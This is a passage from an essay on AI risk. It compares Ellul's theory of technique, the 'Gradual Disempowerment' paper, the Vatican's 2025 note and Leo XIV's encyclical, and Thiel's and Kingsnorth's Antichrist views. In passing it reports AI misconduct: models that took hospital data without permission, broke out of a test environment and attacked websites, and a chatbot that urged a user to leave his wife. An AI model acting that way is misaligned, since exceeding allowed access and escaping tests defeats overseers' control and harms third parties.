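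Ellul argued that technique grows by its own logic. Once people can calculate which method is most efficient, the choice is settled, and anyone who prefers another method loses to rivals who do not. Each method makes others possible and also causes problems that call for more methods, as cars made traffic engineering necessary. Meanwhile, people lose sight of the original goals. Ellul observed that even comfort, once an aim of technology, is sacrificed when technology requires it, and he pointed to the scientists who lived in isolation in the desert at Los Alamos. He concluded that "it is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". Pope Francis later called a similar rule of efficiency, control and profit the "technocratic paradigm".

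Two of the remedies that Ellul rejected resemble modern proposals for AI. Some technicians hoped that "thinking machines" would help people cope with a world too complicated for them. Ellul replied that these were only techniques of a second degree. Others wanted to find humanity's true goals by measuring human needs. He objected that this would leave out whatever resists measurement. AI developers face the same problem whenever they turn what people want into a score. The designers of the simulated agent that put a bucket over its head ran into it.

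### Why Ellul looked for freedom outside society

Ellul was a Christian, but he did not think that spiritual growth would make technology safe. The philosopher Henri Bergson and the Catholic writer Emmanuel Mounier had said something like this, and Ellul mocked them for thinking that "an additional quantity of soul" would restore control. He thought that technical society absorbs spiritual life along with everything else. An employer who offers meditation classes so that staff can bear more pressure has turned meditation into a technique.

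A faith that people adopt because it is useful therefore cannot free them from the rule of usefulness. Freedom has to come from something people cannot use, and in Ellul's Christian books it comes from God. He therefore recommended "non-power", the decision not to do everything one is able to do. EBSCO notes that he confronted his sociology with his theology rather than trying to merge them. A reader can accept the sociology alone, but it then describes a loss of freedom with no way to regain it.

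Ellul did not regard his forecast as certain. In his foreword to the American edition, he named three things that would prove it wrong: a general war, an intervention by God, or enough people becoming aware of the threat and asserting their freedom. *Ellul and Technique*, a page on the website of the society that studies his work, also describes a way out, but only through a worldwide change of values, because it holds that particular choices no longer matter much. These conditions are hard to reconcile with his claim that it is vanity to think technology can be checked. If people can prove the forecast wrong by acting, then technology can be checked, and the book is a warning rather than a law of history.

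In an admiring foreword to Ellul's book, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton made the fair complaint that Ellul used historical evidence sparingly and without much assurance. Ellul wrote, for example, that the artificial necessities of technical society are no less harsh than the natural ones. But the share of children worldwide who die before the age of five has fallen from more than one in five in 1950 to fewer than one in twenty now. Ellul could answer that he was writing about freedom, though freedom would not make up for the loss of a child.

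Ellul also took technicians' promises too readily. His last chapter reports forecasts for the year 2000 that American and Russian scientists made for the magazine *L'Express* in 1960. They predicted routine voyages to the moon, wholly synthetic food, a ban on natural reproduction, and a world population four times larger. The population roughly doubled, and none of the others happened. The forecasts were not Ellul's own, but he presented the scientists' qualifications as beyond dispute. What people choose to do with technology can be very different from what experts say it will do.

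### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument similar to Ellul's, though it cites neither him nor Heidegger. In the technical account, AI systems pursue unwanted goals and escape correction. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control of their future even if every AI system did what its users asked, because firms, governments and individuals would each have good reasons to hand a little more control to AI.

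The paper starts from the claim that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well at present, but that this is not automatic. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought to function. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. If AI replaced the workers and soldiers, governments would have less reason to serve their people. The table sets out the argument for each system and the measures the paper proposes.

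| | Why it serves people now | What AI could change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work and spend the wages | Wages shrink, and firms sell less to human customers | The share of output that goes to AI as distinct from labour and capital; major decisions made mainly by AI |
| Culture | Ideas need human hosts, so ideas that destroy their hosts tend to die out | AI systems create and spread ideas among themselves | The share of popular content made mainly by people; the depth of people's relationships with AI |
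| State | It needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Its revenue, administration and police depend on AI | The complexity of laws; the role of AI in courts, policy and security |

Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and a government taxes the AI companies to pay everyone an income. This replaces lost wages, but it leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. The paper compares such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. A weak democracy that adopted AI might have neither advantage.

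The paper and Ellul's book both claim that competition removes choice. Kulveit and colleagues quote a study of states which concludes that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". That sentence could also summarize Ellul's argument. They share his doubts about remedies, describing laws that limit AI's role as stopgaps and saying that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They have less in common with Heidegger. He feared that people would come to see themselves as stock, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will stop needing people even as stock. Either could happen without the other. Someone who lost all economic influence could still see a forest as more than a supply of timber, and someone with a good job might not.

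The paper describes mechanisms that evidence could show to be absent, whereas no evidence could do the same for Enframing. If AI did most of the work in some country and its government remained just as responsive to voters for decades, the paper's argument about the state would be much weaker. Economic measures need careful interpretation, though. Economists recorded a fall in the American labour share after 2000, before modern language models existed, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause. The paper's final step, from lost influence to possible extinction, is much more speculative than the earlier ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents one version of that step in a flowchart, where displaced workers can no longer afford what they need to survive. Redistribution would prevent this, as long as governments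 still had a reason to redistribute.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this paper and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, notes that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption. Ellul made the same assumption about technique as a whole. It can be tested against historical cases.

### Technologies that people have held back

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. A treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972, and nearly all countries have since joined it, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which became hard to hide after anthrax leaked from a plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Still, no state has used biological weapons on a large scale in war since 1945.

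Human cloning is a clearer case. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and many countries soon banned the cloning of human babies. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby has been born, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Scientists continued the research that promised medical benefits, and in 2013 a team in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos.

These cases refute the claim that technology cannot be checked. A defender of Ellul can still make a weaker claim, that people give up only technologies that are not very efficient. Biological weapons are slow and may infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons when it renounced them. Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 cloning attempts, and few parents want a cloned child. Refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer were useful, but governments phased them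 out after chemists had found substitutes. Ellul described this kind of technical solution to a technical problem.

The weaker claim can also fail, if people refuse a method that plainly works. The ban on selling kidneys comes close to being such a case. Patients die waiting for transplants, and some economists argue that a legal market would end the shortage, yet nearly every country except Iran forbids one. Ellul's definition of technique is wide enough to include a market, so moral objections have prevailed over efficiency here for decades. Because people die as a result of this refusal, it tests the claim better than the refusal of cloning does, though it is not necessarily a wiser decision.

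AI is harder to restrict than any of these. A country that gives up biological weapons loses little, but one that keeps AI out of its offices and army may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues say of their own proposals that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and that if only some countries accept it, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries whose people have the least influence. Past agreements seem to have held best where the forbidden thing offered little advantage or breaches were easy to detect. AI offers a large advantage, but breaches may be easier to detect than with biological weapons, because the largest models need huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, while a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant.

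## The Vatican's documents on AI, 2025 and 2026

Unlike Ellul, the Catholic Church believes that people can hold technology back, and it has asked governments and companies to do so with AI. The Vatican published a doctrinal note, *Antiqua et Nova*, in January 2025 under Pope Francis. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), which carries more authority and drew far more attention. Both documents hold that machines do not think. The note also discusses superintelligence and existential risk, and people who worry about losing control of AI have criticised Leo for leaving these subjects out of the encyclical.

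### What the Vatican means by intelligence

The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education wrote the note together. It begins with a confusion over the word "intelligence". AI researchers use the word in a functional sense, in which a system is intelligent if it gives the right responses, however it arrives at them. The note's example is Turing's imitation game. In the Catholic tradition, intelligence belongs to a whole person. Thomas Aquinas held that the same mind works both by reason, which moves step by step towards a conclusion, and by intellect, which grasps a truth directly. People also learn through their bodies and from each other, and the note mentions what someone can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. It concludes that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

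This is a careful form of the soul objection, and its main purpose is to stop anyone from ranking people by what they can do. If intelligence were only performance, someone who performed badly would begin to look like a lesser person. The note gives the examples of an unborn child, an unconscious patient and an old person who is suffering. The argument does not depend on machines being unable to think, and it would matter even more if they outperformed everyone.

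The note's claims about what AI can do are mostly cautious. It acknowledges that AI often rivals or surpasses people in speed and skill at producing text and images, and it says only that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment. The claim in paragraph 45 that even systems that learn by themselves "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them" is less convincing. A defender could argue that OpenAI's model took hospital data without permission in order to finish a task that a person had set. But the simulated agent learned to collect keys, and nobody had assigned it that goal. The same paragraph then acknowledges that people may lose control as systems become better at learning independently, which is close to the last step of the technical account.

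### Weapons and idols

The note uses the phrase "existential risk" in its section on war. Francis had already asked governments to ban weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention, and had said that no machine should ever choose to kill a person. The note argues that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines that destroy on a large scale. It reports that some AI researchers therefore see a threat to the survival of entire regions, or even of humanity, and says this danger "demands serious attention".

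In the technical account, the same danger could arise without anyone building a weapon, because a system with unwanted goals could acquire the means to harm people later. A complete ban on autonomous weapons would not have stopped the OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July 2026. The note also ranks the risk below a "more immediate and pressing concern", which is that malicious people will misuse AI. But it warns that humanity could spiral into self-destruction and does not suggest that God would prevent this, so the Vatican does not share Faithroot's confidence that AI cannot wipe out humanity.

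A later section on people's relationship with God mentions general AI, meaning a system that could do any intellectual task a person can do. The Vatican observes that some people turn to AI for meaning as society drifts away from religion, and it calls this idolatry. AI may be more seductive than the idols in Psalm 115, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI can speak, or at least seems to. The Vatican adds that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, since people designed it and trained it on human writing, and that they end up enslaved to their own work.

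Researchers could test part of this by asking whether people who have left a religion rely on chatbots for guidance more than those who still practise one, but no survey could show whether such reliance is idolatry. The argument also depends on the claim that AI is "but a pale reflection of humanity". A superintelligence would surpass humans in capability, and people would presumably be more tempted to revere it than today's AI.

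### Babel and the walls of Jerusalem

Leo signed his encyclical on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers and began modern Catholic social teaching. The new encyclical applies that teaching to AI. Its first two chapters set out the teaching's history and principles, and it turns to AI in the third.

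The text refers throughout to two building projects from the Bible. In Genesis 11, the people of Babel, who share one language, start building a tower to reach heaven, and God confuses their speech and scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, the people of Jerusalem rebuild their ruined walls, with each group taking a stretch. Leo uses Babel to represent technology that a few people plan for power and efficiency, and Jerusalem to represent work that everyone shares. He says that scientists, workers, teachers, legislators and religious communities each have "their own section of the wall".

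Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, went through the encyclical paragraph by paragraph in *RTMH* and complained that its account of Babel does not match Genesis, where God steps in because the builders, working as one people, will find nothing impossible. Mowshowitz later accepted that Leo was probably following Augustine, who contrasted a city founded on love of self with one founded on love of God. On that reading, the builders' fault is pride. Leo did not use the verse about nothing being impossible to warn about very capable machines, though it would have suited that purpose.

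In Nehemiah's story, neighbouring rulers threatened to attack Jerusalem, and the builders worked with swords at their sides. The story shows how people inside one city can share a task. Countries competing over AI are more like Jerusalem and its neighbours, and the story has no solution for them.

### The technocratic paradigm

Leo took his diagnosis of what goes wrong at Babel from Francis, whose 2015 encyclical *Laudato Si'* described the technocratic paradigm as the rule of efficiency, control and profit. Francis in turn drew on Romano Guardini, an Italian-born priest and philosopher who taught in Germany. In *The End of the Modern World* (1950), Guardini argued that modern people had gained enormous power without learning to use it well. Francis went to Germany in 1986 to write a doctorate on Guardini, which he never finished, and he quoted Guardini repeatedly in *Laudato Si'*.

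Guardini's account leaves more room for action than Ellul's or Heidegger's. If the trouble is that people's sense of responsibility has not kept up with their power, they can try to strengthen it. Leo can therefore describe the same dominance of efficiency that Ellul feared and still ask for laws and schools.

Most of Leo's examples involve a company or office handing over decisions about jobs, credit or public services to a system that has no mercy and cannot hope that a person will change. In August 2026 he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). Mowshowitz replies that law books have no mercy either, and that strict rules often help poor people, who lack connections and face mistrust. He cites American colleges that stopped using a standardised admissions test in the name of equality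 and, he says, ended up with fewer poor students. This is a good objection to the idea that people always judge more kindly than algorithms, and researchers can settle it case by case. It does not answer Leo's other demand, that someone refused a loan should be able to find a person responsible for the refusal.

Leo also wants governments to protect jobs. He thinks payments to the poor may be necessary in emergencies but cannot replace work, because people develop and contribute through working. Kulveit and colleagues distrusted such payments for a different reason, arguing that citizens who live on them have no leverage over the state. The encyclical's remedy is much weaker than its diagnosis, though, because retraining helps when a factory closes and other employers are hiring, but would not help if AI learned the new jobs faster than the workers did.

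### Paragraphs 98 and 99

Critics liked paragraph 98 best and the passage right after it least. In paragraph 98, Leo warns that anything he says about AI may soon be out of date. He adds that even the designers of these systems have only a limited understanding of how they work, because the systems are more "cultivated" than "built". Developers set up the conditions for learning, but what happens inside the resulting system remains largely unknown. This is accurate, and it is why training can produce goals nobody chose.

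In paragraph 99, Leo says that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence". He grants that they often surpass people in speed and computing power, but says they have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, have no conscience, and "do not understand what they produce". He describes their learning as a statistical adaptation to data and feedback, which can be very effective but involves no inner growth.

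In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, whose chess program showed how a machine can pursue a goal without wanting it, praises paragraph 98. He finds paragraph 99 hard to reconcile with it, though he does not call the two contradictory. It is odd to be sure what the internal processes of these systems lack if nobody knows what those processes are.

Leo can avoid the contradiction if his certainty comes from something other than inspecting the machines. Some of his denials need no inspection, since a language model plainly has no body. Others depend on what the words mean. If understanding requires a soul, or a life among other people, then a system without these cannot understand, whatever engineers find inside it. So the paragraphs can both be true, but only because paragraph 99 is mostly theology, even though it looks like a report on the systems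 and many readers will take it as one.

Häggström thinks this makes the Pope's position more respectable than that of secular critics who say the same thing. Those critics often argue that a language model cannot be intelligent because it only predicts the next word or only multiplies matrices. Häggström replies that a human brain consists of atoms bumping into each other, yet intelligence emerges from it. He thinks secular critics have no good answer to this, but Leo does because he believes that people are more than their atoms and have immortal souls from God. Häggström considers that belief false but coherent.

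Coherence takes Leo only as far as the claim that machines lack understanding. A Christian in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and supports much research on AI risk, saw a further problem in paragraph 99. This reader accepted that AI does not bear the image of God, but thought the paragraph came close to equating a lack of human understanding with a lack of capability. Someone could easily conclude from it that AI will never match people at mental work. The text does not state this, and the reader was not sure that Leo meant it. But people remember sentences like "they do not understand what they produce", and most will not hear this one in its theological sense.

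### The silence about superintelligence

Shakeel Hashim criticised the encyclical for what it leaves out in Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026). He thought much of it read like a 2022 paper on AI ethics, with its attention to biased algorithms, water use and data ownership. Leo does not discuss general AI or the catastrophic risks that leading scientists associate with it, although the Vatican had discussed both sixteen months earlier. One of Hashim's readers asked whether the head of an AI company would rather the encyclical contained a lecture on water consumption or a demand that no leading model go on sale without independent testing.

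Mowshowitz traces the gap to paragraph 99. He says Leo rules out AI minds almost without argument and then has no reason to discuss what happens when AI becomes much smarter than people. Häggström similarly thinks that someone who denies that AI has real intelligence can easily go on to assume that it will never challenge humanity's place in the world.

Paragraph 12 of the Vatican's 2025 note denies that AI can think, yet paragraph 101 takes existential risk seriously. This counts against the otherwise plausible explanation that the denial leads people to dismiss the risk. The denial does not seem to have stopped Pope Leo from taking the risk seriously either. On 28 September 2026, a reporter asked him what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks from AI. He answered that fears of AI going rogue, which President Donald Trump had called a hoax, were not "fake news",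 and that "we can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen", according to AP's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*. Leo added that he was not in panic mode and slept at night.

He gave that answer on an aeroplane, and it has none of the authority of an encyclical. But it shows that by September he did not consider the risk too remote to discuss.

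There are better explanations for the silence. Popes write encyclicals to last, and a forecast about superintelligence could look foolish within a few years. *Magnifica Humanitas* also belongs to a tradition concerned with work, justice and war. Mowshowitz quotes a Catholic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at ten per cent and thought that critics had expected the wrong thing. He saw the encyclical as being about social teaching in an age of AI, and feared that people would overlook paragraph 98. Another of Hashim's readers defended the caution because nobody knows whether progress will level off, and warnings that sound exaggerated can backfire.

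These are fair reasons to leave out a forecast, but weaker reasons to leave out the subject. Leo could have repeated what the Vatican had already published about it, or said that companies should not try to build something they could not control, without guessing a date. The encyclical also does not mention the risk of AI helping terrorists make biological weapons, which does not depend on any assumptions about machine minds.

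Häggström's final complaint is that AI wrote large parts of the encyclical. He considers the evidence overwhelming, and reports that one analyst named Anthropic's Claude as the most likely assistant. Leo signed the text and is responsible for it, whoever drafted it. But if Häggström is right, an AI system may have helped write the paragraph in which Leo says such systems understand nothing, and readers worried about alignment will want to know what else it contributed.

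### What Chris Olah told the Pope

Leo launched the encyclical in person on 25 May 2026, which popes rarely do. One of the speakers was Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads a team that studies what happens inside AI models. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026), he agreed with paragraph 98, saying that models are "grown" and remain mysterious even to those who train them. He added that his team keeps finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He said he did not know what this meant and thought it deserved continued study.

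Mowshowitz is right that this does not strictly contradict the statement that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain. It does sound like a polite contradiction, and the policy writer Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called it a flat one. The word "functionally" matters here, because a state that functionally mirrors fear might be a pattern of activity that appears when a model reads about a threat and makes its next words more cautious. Researchers can test whether such a pattern exists by strengthening it artificially and watching whether the model's behaviour changes. The test would not show whether the model feels anything, so Leo could accept all of Olah's measurements without giving up his statement.

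Olah's findings do call the word "imitate" into question. Paragraph 99 mostly describes AI as copying human language and behaviour, the way an actor can imitate fear with his face alone. If Olah is right, a state inside the model also plays part of the role that fear plays in a person. A believer can still say that the model doesn't feel fear, but an engineer who wants to predict what it will do needs to know about that state either way.

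Olah presented no data in his speech, and his company sells the models he was describing. He acknowledged to the Vatican audience that every leading AI company works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. Outside researchers can look for similar states in models whose inner workings are public, and their results would be more convincing than his account.

In his own speech, Leo thanked Olah for coming and accepted his invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak" (*Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, 2026). His view of AI did not change, and in October he told a meeting of scientists at the Vatican that AI systems are tools and not persons, according to Mediafax's *Papa Leon al XIV-lea, avertisment privind inteligența artificială*.

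### Slower adoption and a disarmed AI

In paragraph 106 Leo defends "rigorous evaluation and even, at times, a slower pace in adopting AI" as a form of care for the human family. He argues that technology is growing faster than the norms and institutions that should govern it. Slower adoption would help workers and schools, and would give a hospital time to check a system before relying on it. But it would not address a danger that arises before release, as when OpenAI's models attacked outside websites while the company was still testing them.

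Leo goes further in paragraph 107, saying that aligning AI with human values is not enough unless people can openly discuss which values, because otherwise "those who control AI will impose their own moral vision". He wants politics to be able to slow things down when everything is accelerating. Häggström warmly welcomes both the concern about concentrated power and the willingness to slow down.

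The paragraph assumes that a company can give an AI system whatever morality it chooses, but according to the technical account, nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Leo fears that alignment will succeed on behalf of a few people, while the technical worry is that it will fail for everyone. Both fears can be justified, and the same company could first fail to control a weak system and later use a stronger one to dominate its competitors. But the two fears lead to different priorities, because public debate about values would not help if the system did not adopt the values the public chose.

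Mowshowitz also dislikes the paragraph because he thinks giving "communities" time to take part and ask questions would lead to obstruction. Leo does not say who would have a vote or a veto. The Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which holds that decisions belong at the most local level that can handle them, fits AI only in part. A diocese or a country could reasonably want a chatbot to follow local customs, but a safeguard against making a pathogen has to be the same everywhere, because one careless place would be enough for someone to make one.

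In paragraph 110 Leo says that AI must be "disarmed", by which he means more than a ban on weapons. He wants to free AI from the competitive attitude with which companies and states pursue "ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets", and from the belief that technical power confers a right to govern. Paragraph 200 calls for a framework, including an international one, "to curb the technological arms race" and protect civilians. Mowshowitz thinks this is the wrong target and that an agreement should cover the most capable AI models. Paragraph 200 is in the chapter on war, so on its own it hardly applies to the race between companies, but a reader could argue that it should by reading it together with paragraph 110.

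### Sorting the paragraphs

The encyclical makes claims about what AI systems are, what is happening in society, and what people ought to value. A paragraph can contain more than one kind of claim, so the table separates them.

| Paragraph and claim | Subject | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 98: Even designers have a limited understanding of their systems | Systems | Researchers reliably predict a new model's behaviour from its inner workings |
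| 99: AI systems do not understand what they produce | Systems | Good answers to searching questions, if that is what "understand" means; otherwise nothing |
| 99: They feel neither joy nor pain | Systems | No agreed observation |
| 106: Institutions change more slowly than AI | Society | Effective rules are in force before the systems they cover |
| 107: Those who control AI will impose their own morality | Society | Developers change their models' values after public debate, or cannot instil values reliably |
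| 107: A moral AI is not enough if a few people decide its morality | Value | No observation by itself |
| 110: Technical power gives nobody a right to govern | Value | No observation by itself |
| 200: Governments must curb the arms race | Value, based on a claim about society | Strong evidence that the race makes civilians safer would weaken it |

The claims about society are the most useful to test. To check paragraph 107, researchers could put moral questions to the leading models and to large samples of people in many countries, and see whose answers the models' answers most resemble. If the models consistently matched the views of educated people in the countries where the companies are based, that would support Leo, although the training data might explain the match as well as executives' decisions would. To test paragraph 106, researchers would first have to agree on which rules count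 as effective.

The claims about value are not weak just because they can't be tested. Most people who reject Catholicism would agree that skill at building machines gives no one a right to rule. The difficulty is paragraph 99, which contains the sentences that sound most like factual claims about AI and are hardest to check.

### What is said to protect people

Both documents put dignity first. They describe it as God's gift, which does not depend on ability, wealth or good behaviour. Dignity gives people a reason to refuse to treat others as data, and it is a foundation for laws that forbid this, but it cannot stop a machine from doing anything. It is also part of an answer to Ball, who said he wanted the Church to consider what people should do when they are no longer the smartest beings on the planet, and did not want the Pope to give AI a soul. If a person's worth never depended on intelligence,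 no longer being the smartest would not reduce it. Leo had the premises for this argument but did not apply them to superintelligence.

Grace, God's freely given help, protects people in a different way. The 2025 note says that the challenges of a technological society are ultimately spiritual, and that meeting them takes more spirituality and the help of the Holy Spirit. Leo ends his encyclical with the Eucharist and holds that people can become more than human only through God. He accepts medicine that relieves suffering, but he criticises the wish to treat every limit as a defect and writes that humanity often flourishes through its limitations. Mowshowitz found this somewhat hypocritical from a man who promises the faithful eternal life. Leo would reply that eternal life is a gift, and that he objects to the idea that people can manufacture it. Neither document says that grace will prevent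 a catastrophe.

The encyclical's most practical point about individuals concerns relationships. Leo accepts that a chatbot's words of comfort can be helpful, but he worries that users will "gradually lose the very desire to form genuine human connections", more than that they will mistake the chatbot for a person. Psychologists could test this claim by following lonely people, some of whom use AI companions, for several years and asking whether they still look for friends. They would have to allow for the fact that people who have already given up on company may be the most likely to start using AI companions.

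Leo also wants the law to require independent oversight, decisions that people can challenge, and an identifiable human being responsible for every lethal decision. Mowshowitz objects that nobody can fully trace how a large model reached a decision, so a strict version of this rule would amount to a ban on letting AI decide. Leo does intend a ban for decisions about killing. In October he also rejected legal personhood for AI, because it could blur human responsibility and leave the victims of a bad decision facing an impersonal entity. This argument is sound whether or not machines have souls, since legal personhood could let a company blame its software and avoid paying damages.

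The Vatican's diplomats have compared the spread of AI with that of nuclear weapons. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, who leads them, said in September that humanity's future was at stake and that no country could manage alone, according to a report by the Ukrainian news site 24tv based on Reuters. The same report points out a weakness in the comparison, which is that algorithms are invisible, while governments count and guard their warheads. Autonomous weapons may be easier to regulate, and in October Leo urged the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to ban lethal ones.

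## Peter Thiel and Paul Kingsnorth on AI and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, thinks that international rules of the kind Pope Leo asked for could prepare the way for the Antichrist. The English writer Paul Kingsnorth also warns of the Antichrist, but he sees him in the technology that such rules would restrain.

In the New Testament, the word "antichrist" appears only in the letters of John. The writer uses it for anyone who denies that Jesus is the Christ, and says that many antichrists have already come. Later Christians combined this with other passages and arrived at one charismatic ruler who imitates Christ and takes over the world shortly before Christ returns. In 2 Thessalonians, Paul warns of a "man of lawlessness" who will set himself up as God, and says that something, in Greek the *katechon*, is holding him back for now. Revelation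 describes a beast that rules every nation, and says that nobody can buy or sell without its mark. No machines appear in these passages, but some modern readers see AI in Revelation 13:15, where a second beast makes an image of the first one speak.

### Thiel's missing mechanism

Thiel had lectured on the subject at Oxford, Harvard and the University of Austin before he gave four private talks in San Francisco in September 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) gives a fairly friendly account of the leaked recordings. He starts from a gap in two old works of fiction, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charming humanitarian becomes ruler of the world, but neither author explains very well how. Thiel complained to the Hoover Institution in October 2024 that the Antichrist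 in these stories just gives hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember afterwards.

Thiel thinks the years since 1945 have shown how the Antichrist could take power. People now know of weapons that could end civilisation, and frightened people will accept a ruler they would otherwise refuse. In his view, the Antichrist will therefore talk constantly about Armageddon, the final catastrophe, and offer to prevent it. Thiel takes the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety", from 1 Thessalonians 5:3, where sudden destruction comes upon people who are saying those words. The verse does not mention an Antichrist.

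Thiel connects this to AI through Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who set out the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom has argued that some future invention might make mass destruction easy, and that preventing it could take effective global governance and extremely effective policing. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that for AI this means stopping anyone from programming it, so somebody would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". A government that did so would have no rival to check it and no border for people to escape across, and Thiel compared it to "East Germany with no escape". He added that the monitoring might fail anyway and the AI might still go mad.

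In San Francisco, Thiel called Bostrom, the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Thiel had once funded Yudkowsky's work. According to Gizmodo, he said that the Antichrist of our century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that Thiel thinks the three serve evil unknowingly, by helping to build the treaties and regulators that a future tyrant would need.

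Thiel accepts that the technologies are dangerous but thinks doing without them is more dangerous. Without economic growth, he argues, people can gain only at each other's expense, and politics turns nasty and then totalitarian. He also told the Hoover Institution that we should worry far more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon, because nobody worries about the Antichrist. That neglect is a reason to consider the danger, but it doesn't show that the Antichrist is more likely than Armageddon.

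### From Rome to Nashville

According to the National Catholic Reporter, Thiel took the lectures to Rome in March 2026, a few blocks from the Vatican, and the Catholic universities first associated with the event later denied any official involvement. In July he and Sam Wolfe published an essay in the journal First Things that presented the late Pope Benedict XVI as someone who had also watched for the Antichrist.

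Thiel has been ruder about Pope Leo XIV than about Benedict. In Berlin on 24 September he called Leo "a useful idiot for the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. Politico then obtained recordings of two lectures he gave in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October, in which he said that the Pope had taken up AI because he needed something popular to distract people from the Church's child abuse scandals. *In Fourth Attack, Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV of Using AI*, an article in Letters from Leo, a newsletter that supports the Pope, points out that Leo told the cardinals on 10 May 2025, two days after his election, that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. The date doesn't prove his motive, but it makes it hard to believe that he took up AI in a hurry to change the subject.

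Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse*, a critical piece on a conservative site, reports that in Nashville Thiel's answer to the Antichrist began with America, which he sees as the only country powerful enough to hold the Antichrist back. He had argued earlier, in San Francisco, that anything strong enough to be the *katechon* is strong enough to become the Antichrist, and that the United States is the natural candidate for both. He also conceded there that companies like PayPal and Palantir set out as alternatives to government power and "get partially co-opted", according to transcripts quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*

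### Kingsnorth's Machine

Kingsnorth came to the subject of the Antichrist through environmentalism. He worked for the Ecologist magazine and co-founded the Dark Mountain Project, which publishes writing about ecological collapse. He then moved to an Irish smallholding and joined the Romanian Orthodox Church, according to The Spectator Australia. A reviewer quoted on his website calls him "in many ways the anti-Thiel".

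Kingsnorth's book *Against the Machine* came out in 2025, around the time of Thiel's San Francisco lectures. The Machine is Kingsnorth's name for modern civilisation as a single system, including its faith in progress and its ever faster technology. Wayfare's review *The AntiChrist Is Hiding Inside Your Smart Fridge* describes the world's roads, internet cables and electrical wires as the Machine's body, and identifies the system, rather than any individual ruler, as Kingsnorth's Antichrist. Much of this diagnosis comes from Ellul, as Wayfare's *Choosing God or the Machine* notes. Ellul and Kingsnorth both describe a way of life that absorbs whatever people set against it.

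Unlike Ellul, Kingsnorth thinks something may be alive in the technology. He borrows from the French Sufi mystic René Guénon, who wrote in 1945 that the West had fallen under the "Reign of Quantity". Ethos' *Book Review* reports that Kingsnorth connects this with Ahriman, the spirit whom Steiner's followers also blame for AI. Pinchbeck, a writer on mysticism, describes this as an autonomous, non-human entity that uses people to build itself a body. If so, engineers who believe they are making a product are giving a voice to something that existed before them. A reviewer in Crisis Magazine's *Against the Machine?* found that this confirmed his suspicion that AI is demonic.

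People who think a spirit can speak through AI can point to strange conversations with chatbots. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. A reader of Kingsnorth might take this as a spirit speaking. An engineer would attribute it to the novels and internet forums in the training data, and to a very long conversation that had drifted far from anything Microsoft had tested. Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, and the outbursts became much rarer. A believer can answer that a spirit would work through whatever the software permits, but then both explanations would lead us to expect the same conversations, and the limit was based on the engineer's explanation.

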